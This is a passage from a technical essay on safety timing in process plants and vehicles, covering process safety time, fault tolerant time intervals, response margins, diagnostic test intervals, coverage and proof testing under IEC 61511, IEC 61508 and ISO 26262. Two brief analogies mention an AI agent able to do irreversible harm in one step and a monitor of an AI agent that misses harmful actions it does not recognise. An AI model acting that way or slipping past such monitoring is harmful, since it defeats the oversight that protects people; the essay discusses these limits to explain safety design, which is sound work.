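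Mistakes arise when someone takes the deadline from one convention and the response time from another. Equipment that needs 12 minutes after the trip appears to fit within a PST of 16 minutes, but the trip comes at minute 7, so the equipment finishes at minute 19. The common rule of responding within half the PST does not reliably prevent this. If the temperature rises steadily and the trip point is 100 °C, the rule allows eight minutes when the equipment has only four.

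Marszal's main complaint about clause 10.3.2, which compares the response time with the PST, is that a reader can easily take "response time" to mean the time after the trip. He is right about the wording, but the note to the definition rules out this reading by requiring the SIF to detect the failure and complete its action in time.

Unlike the other conventions, starting the clock at the failure lets engineers compare different ways of detecting the same failure. A sensor that measured coolant flow could trip the reactor soon after minute 1 and leave the equipment almost 15 minutes instead of nine. Someone who has only the nine-minute figure cannot tell that the choice of a temperature sensor has already used up seven minutes. But a flow sensor would miss overheating with other causes, such as coolant that flows normally but is too warm, so a plant might well keep the temperature trip.

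Causes still have to be considered when the clock starts at the trip point. Suppose a mistake in the feed heats the reactor at 10 °C a minute. The temperature then rises from 90 °C to 110 °C in two minutes, and the sensor's lag takes up one of them. The SIF has to be fast enough for this case even if pump failures are far more common.

The remaining difference between Dearden and Marszal is where they count the sensor's lag. Dearden includes it in the sensor's response time and adds it to the delays of the logic unit and the valve. Under Marszal's scheme, it shortens the deadline instead. A heavier thermowell that adds another minute of lag would cut the MERT from nine minutes to eight, and an engineer who treated nine as a fixed property of the reactor would miss the change.

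The MERT is the most convenient figure for the equipment, though, because engineers can compare it directly with the time between a signal and a closed valve. The most useful specification would probably give both the PST and the MERT, along with the trip point and lag that connect them.

### What the next edition may change

Marszal said in January 2025 that the next edition would base the response-time requirement on the MERT, which he said other standards already use, including the IEC's machinery standard. The committee had discussed the matter at length in Houston in late 2024. Marszal says the term "process safety time" will stay because so many people use it, and that Part 2 of the standard will include more guidance on it. According to the episode's published summary, however, the committee is retiring process safety time altogether.

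He hoped then that the new edition would come out in 2026, and in a later episode of the Kenexis podcast he still described it as forthcoming. IEC (2026) published a pack of the whole series on 13 February that still contained the 2016 edition of Part 1, with its 2017 amendment. A standards shop lists the guidance volume, IEC (2016), as current.

The revision of IEC 61511 has not lapsed. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), a presentation by the secretary of the responsible technical committee, lists a maintenance team and its convenor for the standard. The revision of the parent standard, IEC 61508, is further along, since voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026).

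The requirement is still to respond within the PST. The evidence for the switch to the MERT is one committee member's account of work in progress, and the committee could still change the wording, including the points at which the MERT starts and ends.

### Dividing the time among sensor, logic and valve

Once engineers know how long the equipment has to act, they need to divide that time among its parts. Marszal starts from a general requirement that every SIF at a plant act in less than 10 seconds. The sensor gets one second, the logic unit one second and the final element eight.

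The valve gets most of the time because it is the slowest part. By his rule of thumb, a valve moves about one inch a second, so a six-inch valve takes about six seconds to close. Typical sensors with built-in electronics and typical logic units each need 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, so one second is more than enough for either.

In the reactor, a SIF that used its full 10 seconds would finish 7 minutes and 10 seconds after the pump failed. The temperature would be just over 92 °C, and almost nine minutes would remain for the reaction to die down. Marszal says SIFs are generally much faster than they need to be, so he favours one general requirement over a separate calculation for each component. Engineers then check every SIF against it and record the exceptions.

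There are two kinds of exception. Sometimes the equipment cannot meet the limit. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, which brings the SIF's total to 32 seconds. That is acceptable in the reactor, even in the accelerating case, which allows 1.7 minutes, if the reaction then stops quickly enough. In other cases the process cannot wait 10 seconds. A compressor that is spinning too fast may have to stop within a second or two, so all three parts need tighter limits.

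The current clause requires a response time for each SIF. Marszal argues that each component should have its own limit instead, because different people supply them. The valve's manufacturer needs to know how fast the valve must close, the programmer how long the logic unit may take to run its code, and the sensor's manufacturer how often the sensor must update its measurement. None of them can work this out from a 10-second limit for the whole SIF. If each supplied something that took six seconds, all three would be well under the limit, but the SIF would take 18 seconds.

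Another reason to set limits per component is that several SIFs may share one sensor, as Marszal points out when discussing measurement ranges and trip points. If one SIF has 10 seconds and another has two, the sensor has to be fast enough for the second. An engineer can easily overlook this if the two figures are in separate specifications, but not if the sensor's data sheet gives a single limit.

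As with the car's pedal unit, the components' time limits are useful only if their sum fits within the deadline for the whole. Marszal accepts this and does not object to comparing the components' total time with the MERT.

Fixed shares can also be stricter than necessary. If the sensor and the logic unit take 0.3 seconds each and the valve takes nine, the total is 9.6 seconds, so the SIF meets its 10-second limit even though the valve exceeds its eight-second share. Replacing the valve would waste money, so it makes more sense to record an exception.

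The sum has to include delays that may not appear on any component's data sheet. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum post, lists the filtering of input and output signals, the time between the controller's scans, and any delay timer that prevents noise from causing a false trip. If several controllers are involved, the post adds the scan time of each and the time they take to communicate. A delay timer serves the same purpose as the repeated checks on the accelerator pedal. A five-second delay would hardly matter in the reactor but would be far too long for the compressor.

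Dearden also subtracts the delay that results if the SIF trips slightly above its nominal trip point. If the reactor's temperature is rising at 2 °C a minute, a trip error of 1 °C can delay the response by 30 seconds, three times the 10 seconds that Marszal allows for all the equipment. For a slow process like this one, checking the trip setting and the thermowell can therefore gain more time than buying a faster valve.

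## Estimating how much time there is

Before building anything, engineers need to estimate the time available to detect and stop a fault, because the estimate determines whether an ordinary sensor and valve will do or the design needs a spare controller on standby. To make the estimate, they work out how quickly conditions worsen after a fault, which is mostly a matter of physics, and judge at what point the hazardous event begins.

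### Where the hazardous event begins

Three papers published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, try to make the estimate more rigorous. In 2019, Denomme and colleagues proposed a process in which engineers identify timing constraints and write requirements from them throughout development. The process measures the interval from the fault to the violation of a safety goal. The end point is still undefined, because a goal such as "avoid unintended acceleration" doesn't specify how much acceleration is too much.

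For commercial trucks, *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Awowede and colleagues, 2021) defines the end point as a "risk threshold", the distance that a malfunction may move the truck before the risk becomes unreasonable. Many companies develop the electronics of one truck, and they often cannot agree on when a hazardous event begins. Engineers choose a malfunction and a hazardous event from their hazard analysis, design a vehicle experiment to simulate them, set the threshold, and calculate the FTTI from the measured motion. The paper applies the method to unintended acceleration, unintended motion, motion in the wrong direction and longer stopping distances.

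Suppose a fault makes a stationary truck accelerate at 1 m/s². The time it takes to cover a distance *s* at acceleration *a* is √(2*s*/*a*), so a threshold of 0.5 m gives an FTTI of 1.0 second and a threshold of 2 m gives 2.0 seconds. A fourfold disagreement between two companies about the distance therefore changes the time only by a factor of two. The companies can also mark out a distance on a test track, which makes it easier to discuss than a fraction of a second. But a half-metre movement that is harmless in an empty yard could injure a person standing in front of the bumper.

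*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that takes the vehicle's surroundings into account. The Streetscope Collision Hazard Measure scores hazard from 0 to 100 by combining proximity, relative speed and acceleration with traffic, visibility and road conditions. Engineers set a threshold score for each combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and type of harm, such as a side collision or hitting a pedestrian. They then inject a fault, in a simulation or in a test vehicle with a dash camera, and time how long the score takes to exceed the threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its FTTI.

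Someone still has to use judgement to choose the threshold. If the score passes 60 after 0.8 seconds and 80 after 1.1 seconds, choosing 80 gives the designers another 0.3 seconds. But the threshold is now a number that every supplier uses and a reviewer can challenge.

One fault can also have several end points. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, rejects a universal "damage time" because the deadline depends on which consequence the protection is meant to prevent. The deadline may be when a superconducting magnet stops superconducting, when irreversible damage starts, or when oxygen reaches a dangerous level.

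### A car that goes straight on

For a steering failure, Kaihara and colleagues end the interval when part of the car touches the centre of the white line. Their estimate of 0.74 seconds for a tight urban expressway curve comes from geometry. They assume that the wheels straighten when the steering fails, so the car goes straight while the road bends. On a wider curve, with a radius of 380 m, a car travelling at 100 km/h starts to leave its normal path 0.14 seconds after the fault. It then travels 23.63 m in 0.85 seconds before its front corner touches the line, so the FTTI is 0.99 seconds.

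They then checked the formula in a driving simulator connected to real steering hardware:

| Radius of curve | Speed | FTTI by formula | FTTI in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m | 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 1.08 s |
| 230 m | 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 1.06 s |
| 88 m | 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 1.03 s |
| 15 m | 20 km/h | 0.59 s | 1.23 s |

The formula treats the wheels as straightening instantly. That is nearly right on a gentle curve, where the driver or computer has turned the steering wheel by only 17 degrees. On the 15 m bend, the steering wheel starts at 185 degrees, and the simulated car leaves its lane before the wheel returns to centre. A test with a real car on such a bend gave a time close to the simulator's. Kaihara and colleagues conclude that the formula is a reasonable guide for expressways but engineers need a simulator for slow, tight turns.

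The formula gives a shorter time than the simulator in every case, so its errors are on the safe side, but they leave the electronics less time to work with. On the 88 m curve, after subtracting half a second for the car to settle, the formula leaves the electronics 0.24 seconds instead of the 0.53 that the simulator's figure would allow.

### Why correction has to start early

The half second allows for the car's sideways motion, which does not stop the instant the steering is restored. As a simplified example, suppose a fault accelerates a car sideways at 1 m/s² and the edge of the lane is 0.5 m away. After *t* seconds the car has drifted *t*²/2 metres, so it crosses the edge after 1.0 second.

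Now suppose a safety mechanism removes the fault's push and slows the drift at 2 m/s². If it starts at time *t*, the car has already drifted *t*²/2 metres and is moving sideways at *t* metres per second. Stopping that motion takes another *t*²/(2 × 2) metres. To stay in the lane, the car needs

*t*²/2 + *t*²/4 ≤ 0.5

*t*² ≤ 2/3

*t* ≤ 0.82 seconds

If correction starts after 0.9 seconds, a tenth of a second before the car would have crossed the edge, the car still ends up 11 cm over it. Detection, the decision to act and any delay in the steering motor all have to fit into the first 0.82 seconds.

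In general, if the fault pushes at *a*, the correction slows the drift at *b*, and an uncorrected car would cross after *T* seconds, the latest time to start is

*T* / √(1 + *a*/*b*)

A weaker correction has to start earlier. It must start by 0.71 seconds if it slows the drift at 1 m/s², and by 0.58 seconds if it slows the drift at only 0.5 m/s².

A car that starts correcting 0.82 seconds after the fault stays in its lane, even though it keeps drifting until 1.22 seconds, which is later than the FTTI of 1.0 second. Whether the design satisfies FHTI < FTTI therefore depends on how the engineers define the safe state. If they define it as "the steering works again", a correction that starts at 0.95 seconds meets the condition, but the car leaves its lane. Defining it as "the drift has stopped" requires correction to start by 0.67 seconds, which is safe but stricter than necessary. A better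 method is to calculate the latest starting time from the car's motion.

Juez, Amparan and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicle Functions by Simulation-based Fault Injection*, found the same kind of gap in a more detailed simulation. They simulated a small electric car keeping its lane on a city bend at 45 km/h, with 0.8 m to spare on each side. They injected faults of different durations into its control system and compared each run with a fault-free one.

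| Fault | FTTI | Time to detect and react |
|---|---|---|
| Steering stuck at its limit | 196 ms | 70 ms |
| Path planner produces a random path | 327 ms | 155 ms |
| Trajectory controller stuck out of range | 400 ms | 240 ms |

The remaining time is needed to bring the car back under control. For the steering fault, this takes 126 of the 196 ms, so an engineer who designed to the FTTI alone would allow almost three times the 70 ms that are left. Juez and colleagues conclude that the steering needs a redundant backup, whereas reduced operation might be enough when the planner fails.

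These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. A companion paper, *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving* (Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, 2017), reports 645 ms for the worst steering fault at the same speed, even though the car had only 0.655 m to spare. A simulated interval applies only to the car, controller and faults in the model. Juez and colleagues left comparison with real vehicles for future work.

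### Hand calculation, simulation and records in plants

In a process plant, the simplest estimate divides how far a measured quantity still has to go by how fast it is changing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, use

time available = (value at the hazardous event − value at the alarm) / rate of change

They start timing at the alarm, just as Dearden starts at the trip point. Engineers rarely know the pressure at which a vessel would burst, so they use its lower design limit. One of their examples is a distillation column with a trip at 0.9 bar and a limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a minute (an invented rate), it would take 8.8 minutes to go from the trip point to the limit.

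The accuracy of the estimate depends on the rate used to calculate it. Soponpalarom (2026), in *Process Safety Time (PST)*, a presentation from Chevron Thailand, calculates how long a vessel takes to overpressure when a gas valve upstream fails open. The hand calculation divides the amount of gas the vessel can still hold by the largest credible net inflow. It gives 5.5 seconds for one vessel, compared with 15.3 seconds in a dynamic simulation, which follows the process moment by moment. For another vessel, it gives 4.6 seconds, compared with 6.0 in the simulation. The hand calculation is cautious here, probably because it holds the inflow at its maximum, whereas the actual inflow falls as the vessel's pressure rises. A shut-off valve that takes ten seconds to close would be too slow for both vessels according to the hand calculation, but fast enough for the first according to the simulation.

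A hand calculation can dangerously overestimate the PST of a runaway reaction. According to AIChE's *Chemical Hazard Engineering Fundamentals CHEF QA*, a typical reaction roughly doubles in speed with every 10 °C, as in the accelerating version of the reactor that loses its cooling. An engineer who assumed that this reactor would keep heating at its initial rate would calculate a PST of 16 minutes instead of 7.3. Using the fastest rate, 16 °C a minute, would give 2.9 minutes, which is safe but might rule out equipment that is fast enough. Simple division works much better for a tank that fills at a steady rate than for a reactor, which is one reason why Vestal and Falin use different methods for overfilling, high pressure from abnormal heat and high temperature.

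Akintoye and Harrow adjust their hand estimates with a dynamic simulation, which can represent such changes in rate. Simulation can also show that the obvious measurement is the wrong one to time. Gould's PTQ article *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (2025) describes a steam system at a British refinery that sprays water into hot steam to cool it. Older pipes downstream can withstand only 280 °C. When part of the spray fails, the steam passes 280 °C after 44 seconds, but the pipe wall takes 6 minutes and 56 seconds to get that hot. If all the spray fails, the steam passes 280 °C after six seconds and the pipe wall after 5 minutes and 6 seconds. Someone who timed the steam instead of the pipe wall would conclude that no ordinary valve could close in time.

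Gould's team could not simulate how the plant's control system would respond to the partial failure, because its settings would not exist until engineers commissioned the plant. The control system might recover by itself, but the simulation assumes no help from it and holds the remaining spray valve in a fixed position. A simulation also cannot reveal a failure that nobody thought to include.

Records of past upsets show what really happened, including events nobody foresaw. But in most of them the protection worked, so the record stops before the dangerous part. If the accelerating reactor trips at 90 °C, the last recorded rate is 4 °C a minute. Extrapolating from that rate gives five minutes until decomposition at 110 °C, but the actual time was 2.7 minutes. Records also cover only situations that have already occurred, and a new plant has no records.

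They are more useful for checking assumptions about normal operation. For example, Soponpalarom's diagram of the gas calculation uses the lowest outlet flow in the plant's history. Soponpalarom also reports several cases in which the PST turned out to be shorter than the safeguard's response time, and warns that the original design assumptions may no longer hold as operations change. An estimate made before construction therefore needs to be repeated during the plant's life.

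### The shortest time over all situations

Engineers design for the shortest time that any situation allows, rather than the average. If half of all situations allow two seconds and the other half allow 0.5, a mechanism that takes the average of 1.25 seconds is too late half the time. A safety mechanism also usually can't tell which situation it is in. As PTQ points out, the trip in the steam system only measures temperature and does not identify the failure behind it.

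One extreme situation can then reduce the available time to zero. In the steering example, a car 50 cm from the edge of its lane has to start correcting within 0.82 seconds. At 12.5 cm it has 0.41 seconds, and at 2 cm it has 0.16 seconds. If a wheel is already on the line, there is no time left and no detector can help. The same problem arises for an AI agent that can do irreversible harm in a single step.

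Engineers should first check that the extreme result is real. Kaihara and colleagues' formula gives the 15 m bend the least time of the four, only 0.09 seconds after the half second for settling. But the formula does not work for this bend, which has the most time of the four in the simulator, 0.73 seconds.

Anyone estimating an FTTI also has to decide which situations to include. Kaihara and colleagues took most of their curves and speeds from Japan's road design rules, which excludes a car taking a hairpin at 100 km/h. Soponpalarom starts from physically plausible scenarios and lists misapplying the worst case as a common pitfall. Leaving out a situation because it is inconvenient is no better than lengthening an FTTI because the design can't meet it. If a car can get into an excluded situation, something has to prevent that, such as a speed limit that the car itself enforces.

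Sometimes a protection system can distinguish between situations well enough to have two deadlines. Gould's design has one trip at 280 °C, which waits five minutes to give the control system a chance to recover, and another at 400 °C, which acts immediately. In the partial failure, the steam levels off at 393 °C, below the upper trip. When all the spray fails, the steam reaches 400 °C after 3 minutes and 47 seconds. Once the trip acts, the equipment has 1 minute and 12 seconds to respond in the partial failure and 1 minute and 19 seconds in the total one. Its estimated response time is 15 to 60 seconds. A single trip at 280 °C with a five-minute delay would have left the equipment no time to respond to a total failure.

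### Making more time

When the shortest time is too short, engineers can use a faster safety mechanism or change the system so that there is more time.

Limiting the operating conditions is often the easiest way to gain time. On the 380 m curve, the car covers the same 23.63 m before touching the line whatever its speed, so slowing from 100 to 50 km/h doubles the time from 0.85 to 1.7 seconds. Engineers could also limit how hard the steering motor can push. If a fault could accelerate the car sideways at only 0.25 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the car would take two seconds instead of one to drift 0.5 m. However, the weaker motor might not be able to steer around an obstacle. A software limit would avoid this problem only if it could be relaxed when necessary, and it would be useless if the same fault could disable it.

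Plants can slow the process itself. By Soponpalarom's formula, doubling a vessel's room for gas doubles the time it takes to reach its limit, and so does restricting the inlet pipe enough to halve the largest possible net inflow. But the restriction may reduce production, and a larger vessel releases more gas if it ruptures. AIChE recommends storing reactive chemicals at a temperature well below the point of no return, beyond which a reaction generates heat faster than it can lose it. If that isn't feasible, the time to the maximum reaction rate should be months or longer, so that the plant uses up the material first.

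Extra time is useful only if the protection can detect the fault early enough to use it. Suppose engineers run the accelerating reactor at 60 °C instead of 80 °C, where it initially heats at 0.5 °C a minute. The PST rises from 7.3 minutes to 29. But if they leave the trip at 90 °C, the reactor still heats from there to 110 °C as fast as before, and the equipment has only 1.7 minutes after the sensor's lag. Lowering the trip to 70 °C gives it 12.5 minutes. The drawback of running at 60 °C is that the reaction is only about a quarter as fast.

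Removing the hazard eliminates the deadline. The new pipes in Gould's steam system can withstand 480 °C. If the older pipes downstream could too, the partial spray failure would not endanger them, because the steam levels off at 393 °C, and no trip would be needed to protect them from that failure.

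## Margins, slow decay and faults in the protection itself

Equipment that meets its deadline on the day a plant starts up may miss it ten years later, because valves stick and sensors respond more slowly. Process engineers commonly use the rule of thumb that a safety instrumented function (SIF) should respond within half the process safety time (PST). Dearden tries to work out what the other half is for.

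### An allowance for slowing down

He treats the margin as how much the SIF can slow down before it misses its deadline. Deposits can make a valve stick or a sensor respond more slowly, and worn seals can slow a valve even in clean service. The margin has to last for the mission time, the period after which engineers restore the equipment to as-new condition. It does not cover sudden random failures, which engineers account for in the SIF's probability of failure on demand.

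Suppose a part takes *T* seconds to respond when new and slows by *G* percent a year. After *M* years it takes

*T* × (1 + *GM*/100) seconds if the slowing is linear, or

*T* × *e*^(*GM*/100) seconds if it compounds.

Dearden's condition for an acceptable design is

sensor time + logic time + final element time < PST − trip delay

with each response time taken at the end of that part's mission time. The trip delay allows for a SIF that trips slightly late, and Dearden counts the PST from the trip point instead of the original failure.

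A SIF that takes 10 seconds when new and slows by 2% a year, compounded, takes 10 × *e*^0.2 = 12.2 seconds after ten years. With a trip delay of one second, it needs a PST of more than 13.2 seconds, while the half rule would require 20 seconds.

Responding within half the PST leaves room for the response time to double. Over a mission time of ten years, the response time would double if it grew by about 7% a year compounded, or 10% a year linearly. The corresponding rates are 14% or 20% over five years, and 3.5% or 5% over twenty. The rule gives the same margin for every mission time, and for a clean electrical switch as for a valve that handles a sticky fluid.

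Dearden finds 7% a year "disconcertingly high" and considers it about the most a sound design should allow. Until tests or experience provide a better figure, he suggests 0.5% for logic units and electrical switches, 2% for sensors and valves in clean service, and 7% compounded or 10% linear for parts prone to deposits or corrosion. He offers these values "for want of anything better", so they are one engineer's judgement rather than measurements.

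The model shows that the valve matters most in the 10-second SIF from the previous discussion of response times, where the sensor and logic unit take one second each and the valve takes eight. If the sensor is prone to deposits and the valve is in clean service, after ten years the sensor takes 2.0 seconds, the logic unit 1.05 and the valve 9.8, for a total of 12.8. The sensor's time has doubled, but the valve has added more to the total. If the valve is also prone to deposits, it takes 16 seconds after ten years and 32 after twenty. With a PST of 20 seconds, this SIF satisfies the half rule when new, just meets the deadline after ten years and is far too slow after twenty.

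Periodic tests can show whether the assumed rate was right. Suppose engineers specify a valve that closes in eight seconds, but the one they install closes in six. If it slows by 2% a year, it should take no more than 7.3 seconds after ten years. If a test after four years gives eight seconds, the valve still meets its specification but has slowed by about 7% a year (ln(8/6)/4). At that rate it will take over 12 seconds by year ten. Dearden therefore compares each test with a forecast based on the installed valve's own speed, and requires repairs when a part exceeds its end-of-mission figure early. Where the rate is uncertain, he suggests testing after three, six and twelve months, then less often if the results are good.

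None of this allows for an error in the PST itself. The accelerating reactor's PST was mistakenly taken to be 16 minutes, when it was really 7.3 minutes. Even the half rule could therefore have passed a SIF that took eight minutes, which would have been too long.

### Faster than the limit

Marszal rejects the half rule. On the Kenexis podcast, he says the SIF as a whole only has to respond faster than the maximum equipment response time. He compares the rule to the Nyquist sampling theorem, a signal-processing result that reconstructing a signal requires sampling it more than twice per cycle of its fastest component. If the rule comes from that theorem, it is poorly justified, because closing a valve once has little to do with sampling a signal repeatedly. In *SIF Response Time Calculations*, Chokshi (2026) likewise describes the standards as requiring only that the response time not exceed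 the PST.

Marszal is right about what the standard requires, but a SIF that takes 19 seconds when new, against a limit of 20, will exceed the limit in less than three years if it slows by 2% a year. Dearden's inequality is compatible with Marszal's reading, since it requires only that the SIF stay faster than the limit throughout its mission time. The inequality can justify a narrower margin than the half rule does when a SIF should hardly slow down, as with a sensor that simply switches off a pump motor. Dearden warns that an overcautious time limit can make a design needlessly difficult.

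A narrow margin is safe only if the response time is a true worst case. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* notes that under IEC 61784-3, the standard for safety-related industrial networks, the response time is the sum of the longest guaranteed delay of every part, and measurements serve only as a plausibility check. For parts that take up to one, one and eight seconds, the sum is 10 seconds. A statistical sum (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives only 8.1 seconds, because it assumes that all three are unlikely to be slow together. But a common cause such as cold weather could slow them all at once.

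### Two clocks

A SIF with a seized valve does not respond at all, and the fault may go unnoticed while the process is behaving normally. So besides the time the protection takes to deal with a dangerous process, there is a second time to measure, from when the protection breaks until a person or an automatic test discovers it.

How long the second clock can safely run depends on how often the process needs the protection. The pressure controller in the running example fails about once in ten years, so if the trip is not working for a week, the chance that the vessel will need it during that time is about one in 520. A guard that stops a robot whenever someone approaches might have to act three times an hour, so a week without it would almost certainly expose someone to the moving robot.

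IEC 61508 reflects this in its limits on the diagnostic test interval, the time between automatic checks of the protection. IEC (1999), the final draft of the first edition of Part 2, distinguishes the cases in the table. A single-channel subsystem has no spare to take over.

| Subsystem | Limit on the diagnostic test interval |
|---|---|
| Has a spare channel | Short enough to meet the target for the probability of failure |
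| Single channel, low demand | The same |
| Single channel, high demand or continuous | Test interval plus reaction time less than the PST |

Low demand now means that the process needs the function at most once a year, and high demand means more often. In continuous mode, as NTNU and SINTEF define it, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. The rule in the last row is clause 7.4.3.2.5 of the draft and, according to a question on the support site of the certification company exida, clause 7.4.5.4 of the 2010 edition now in force.

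Brown (2000) explains the reason for this rule in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The tests have to find a fault in the protection early enough for the system to reach a safe state before a fault in the process can cause a hazardous event. In the worst case, the protection breaks just after passing a test and the process goes wrong at the same moment.

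Suppose a guard detects people 3.2 m from the robot's arm. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that machine safety standards generally assume, a person reaches the arm in two seconds. If the robot takes one second to stop, the guard has to test itself more than once a second. With a test every 10 seconds, the robot could keep moving for 11 seconds after the guard failed.

For high-demand functions, the test interval does not have to fit within the PST if the tests run at least 100 times as often as demands arise. For a robot that someone approaches every 20 minutes on average, a test every 12 seconds is enough. Someone who walks up after the guard fails but before the next test is still unprotected. That gap lasts six seconds on average, and the chance of an approach within six seconds is about 0.5%.

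The alternative does not apply when a fault in the subsystem can cause the hazardous event. If the pedal sensor in a car wrongly reports a pressed pedal, the car accelerates at once, so the time available to prevent the hazardous event starts running when the fault occurs. The fault handling time interval in ISO 26262 therefore includes the time needed to detect the fault.

### Is 100 too strict?

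According to exida's *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions Operating in High Demand*, the 2010 edition gives full credit for tests that run at least 100 times as often as demands, provided that a detected failure triggers an automatic shutdown, and no credit for tests that run less often. For one demand a week, exida's *The Meaning of Diagnostic Test Interval and Its Impact on the Performance* calculates that the longest allowed interval between tests is 1.68 hours. A test every two hours would therefore get no credit.

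exida calls the factor excessive. Goble, in *High Demand Diagnostic Credit*, reports a derivation by his colleague J. Bukowski in which tests only twice as frequent as demands earn 78% of the credit. A simple model gives nearly the same figure. If demands arrive at random and there are *x* tests per average gap between demands, the share of detectable failures that a test finds before the next demand is

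*x* × (1 − *e*^(−1/*x*))

This is 79% for *x* = 2, 98% for *x* = 25 and 99.5% for *x* = 100. Nothing special happens at 100, so there is little mathematical reason to drop from full credit to none there.

A large factor protects against a wrong estimate of how often demands arise. If demands turn out to be ten times as frequent as expected, a factor of 100 falls to 10 and the tests still find 95% of the failures in time, whereas a factor of 2 falls to 0.2 and the tests find only 20%. Partial credit is reasonable, but a lower factor requires better evidence about demands.

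The machine safety standard ISO 13849-1 takes a middle course. DGUV's *SISTEMA Cookbook 4*, from the German accident insurers, explains that since 2015 the standard has accepted a factor of 25 if designers add 10% to the calculated rate of dangerous failures. The standard also allows the demand to trigger the test. For example, if a valve fails to close when someone reaches into a machine, the controller detects this and stops the hydraulic pump instead. Stopping the machine this way takes longer, and the whole sequence has to finish before the person can get hurt.

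IEC also requires a response once the fault is detected. A subsystem with a spare channel can keep running while technicians isolate and repair the faulty part, but only for the repair time assumed in the reliability calculation. If the repair takes longer, the system must go to a safe state. A low-demand subsystem without a spare can stay in service during repairs only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working subsystem did.

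### Speed and coverage

Even frequent tests miss some faults. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic tests detect:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / total rate of dangerous failures

Emerson's *Extending Final Element Proof Testing Intervals* notes that failures found in proof tests do not count towards diagnostic coverage. Coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect, not the share of ways to fail. A part may have ten dangerous ways to fail and diagnostics that detect nine, but its coverage is only 50% if the tenth happens as often as the other nine combined.

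Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a safety mechanism with 90% coverage responds in 50 ms. The mechanism misses the other 10% of failures, or one in ten million hours. Cutting the response time to 5 ms would not change that rate, but raising coverage to 99% would reduce it to one in 100 million hours. Similarly, a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions cannot stop a harmful action it doesn't recognise, however fast it responds.

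A high coverage figure can be just as misleading if the response is slow. The table compares two invented mechanisms, each of which takes the same time for every fault it detects.

| Detection and reaction | Coverage | Dangerous failures not handled in 500 ms | Dangerous failures not handled in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 400 ms | 99% | 1% | 100% |

The slower mechanism is ten times better with a deadline of 500 ms and useless with one of 300 ms.

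Most equipment runs several tests at different speeds. Suppose that in the car's pedal unit, a comparison of two sensors detects 70% of dangerous failures within 30 ms, a check on the program's sequence detects another 20% within 100 ms, and a memory sweep detects another 9% within 10 seconds. The data sheet could truthfully list 99% coverage. But if the deadline is 500 ms and the reaction takes 280 ms, only tests that finish within 220 ms help to meet the deadline, and those detect 90% of dangerous failures. In its draft, the IEC accordingly tells designers to consider the intervals of all the tests that contribute to the coverage.

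Listing the two requirements separately therefore lets a supplier meet "99% coverage" with the slow tests and "response within 500 ms" with the fast ones. It is safer to specify the share of dangerous failures, weighted by failure rate, that the system must detect and handle before the deadline.

### Proof tests

Proof tests find some of the failures that automatic tests miss, but technicians often take the safety system out of service to run them. According to Risknowlogy's *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test*, a diagnostic test differs from a proof test in that it runs frequently and automatically, and its result triggers a defined automatic response, which may be just an alarm.

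The interval between proof tests may be a year or more, even for a SIF that has to act within seconds. IEC 61511 bases this interval on the calculated probability of failure, as Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains, and does not use the PST to set it. The usual formula for that probability, half the dangerous failure rate times the test interval, applies only to low-demand functions, as HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* points out.

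That formula also assumes that the test finds everything. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting the process to test the protection is often impractical or even dangerous. The effect can be large. Suppose the vessel's trip has undetected dangerous failures at a rate of 0.02 a year. With a perfect test every year, it fails on 0.02 × 1/2, or 1%, of demands. If the test finds only 80% of the failures and the rest persist for a mission time of 20 years, the average becomes

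0.8 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 4.8%

The risk of an explosion is then almost five times the target. Testing every month would hardly reduce it, because 4 of the 4.8 percentage points come from the second term, which does not depend on the test interval.

A proof test can easily miss slowness. A technician who checks only that the valve closes will pass one that takes 30 seconds instead of eight. Timing the closure takes little effort and reveals the gradual decay that Dearden's margin is meant to absorb.

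### When the tests themselves fail

If the check on the car's pedal sensor breaks so that it always passes, the car still drives normally. The driver is in danger only if the pedal sensor then fails too. In ISO 26262, a multiple-point fault is one that causes harm only in combination with another fault. According to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, such a fault is latent if neither a safety mechanism detects it nor the driver perceives it within the multiple-point fault detection interval.

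The time between tests of the check can be hours, even when the fault tolerant time interval is half a second, because the check only needs to be working when the sensor fails. Suppose the sensor and the check each fail once in a million hours, and the car runs for 5,000 hours in its life. If the car never tests the check, about 12 cars in a million will lose the check and then the sensor. Testing the check every 10 hours reduces this to about one car in 40 million.

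A convenient time to run such a test is when the car is switched on. Bertani and Tancorre of the chip maker STMicroelectronics, with colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino, describe self-tests that a chip can run whenever the car is switched on or off. These tests count only if drivers do this often enough. *Definition of multiple-point fault detection interval* (Wu, 2017) quotes a chip supplier's condition that the average time between resets be shorter than that interval. According to Analog Devices, a plant's safety system may run for 20 or 30 years without being switched off. Engineers therefore have to schedule other times to test it.

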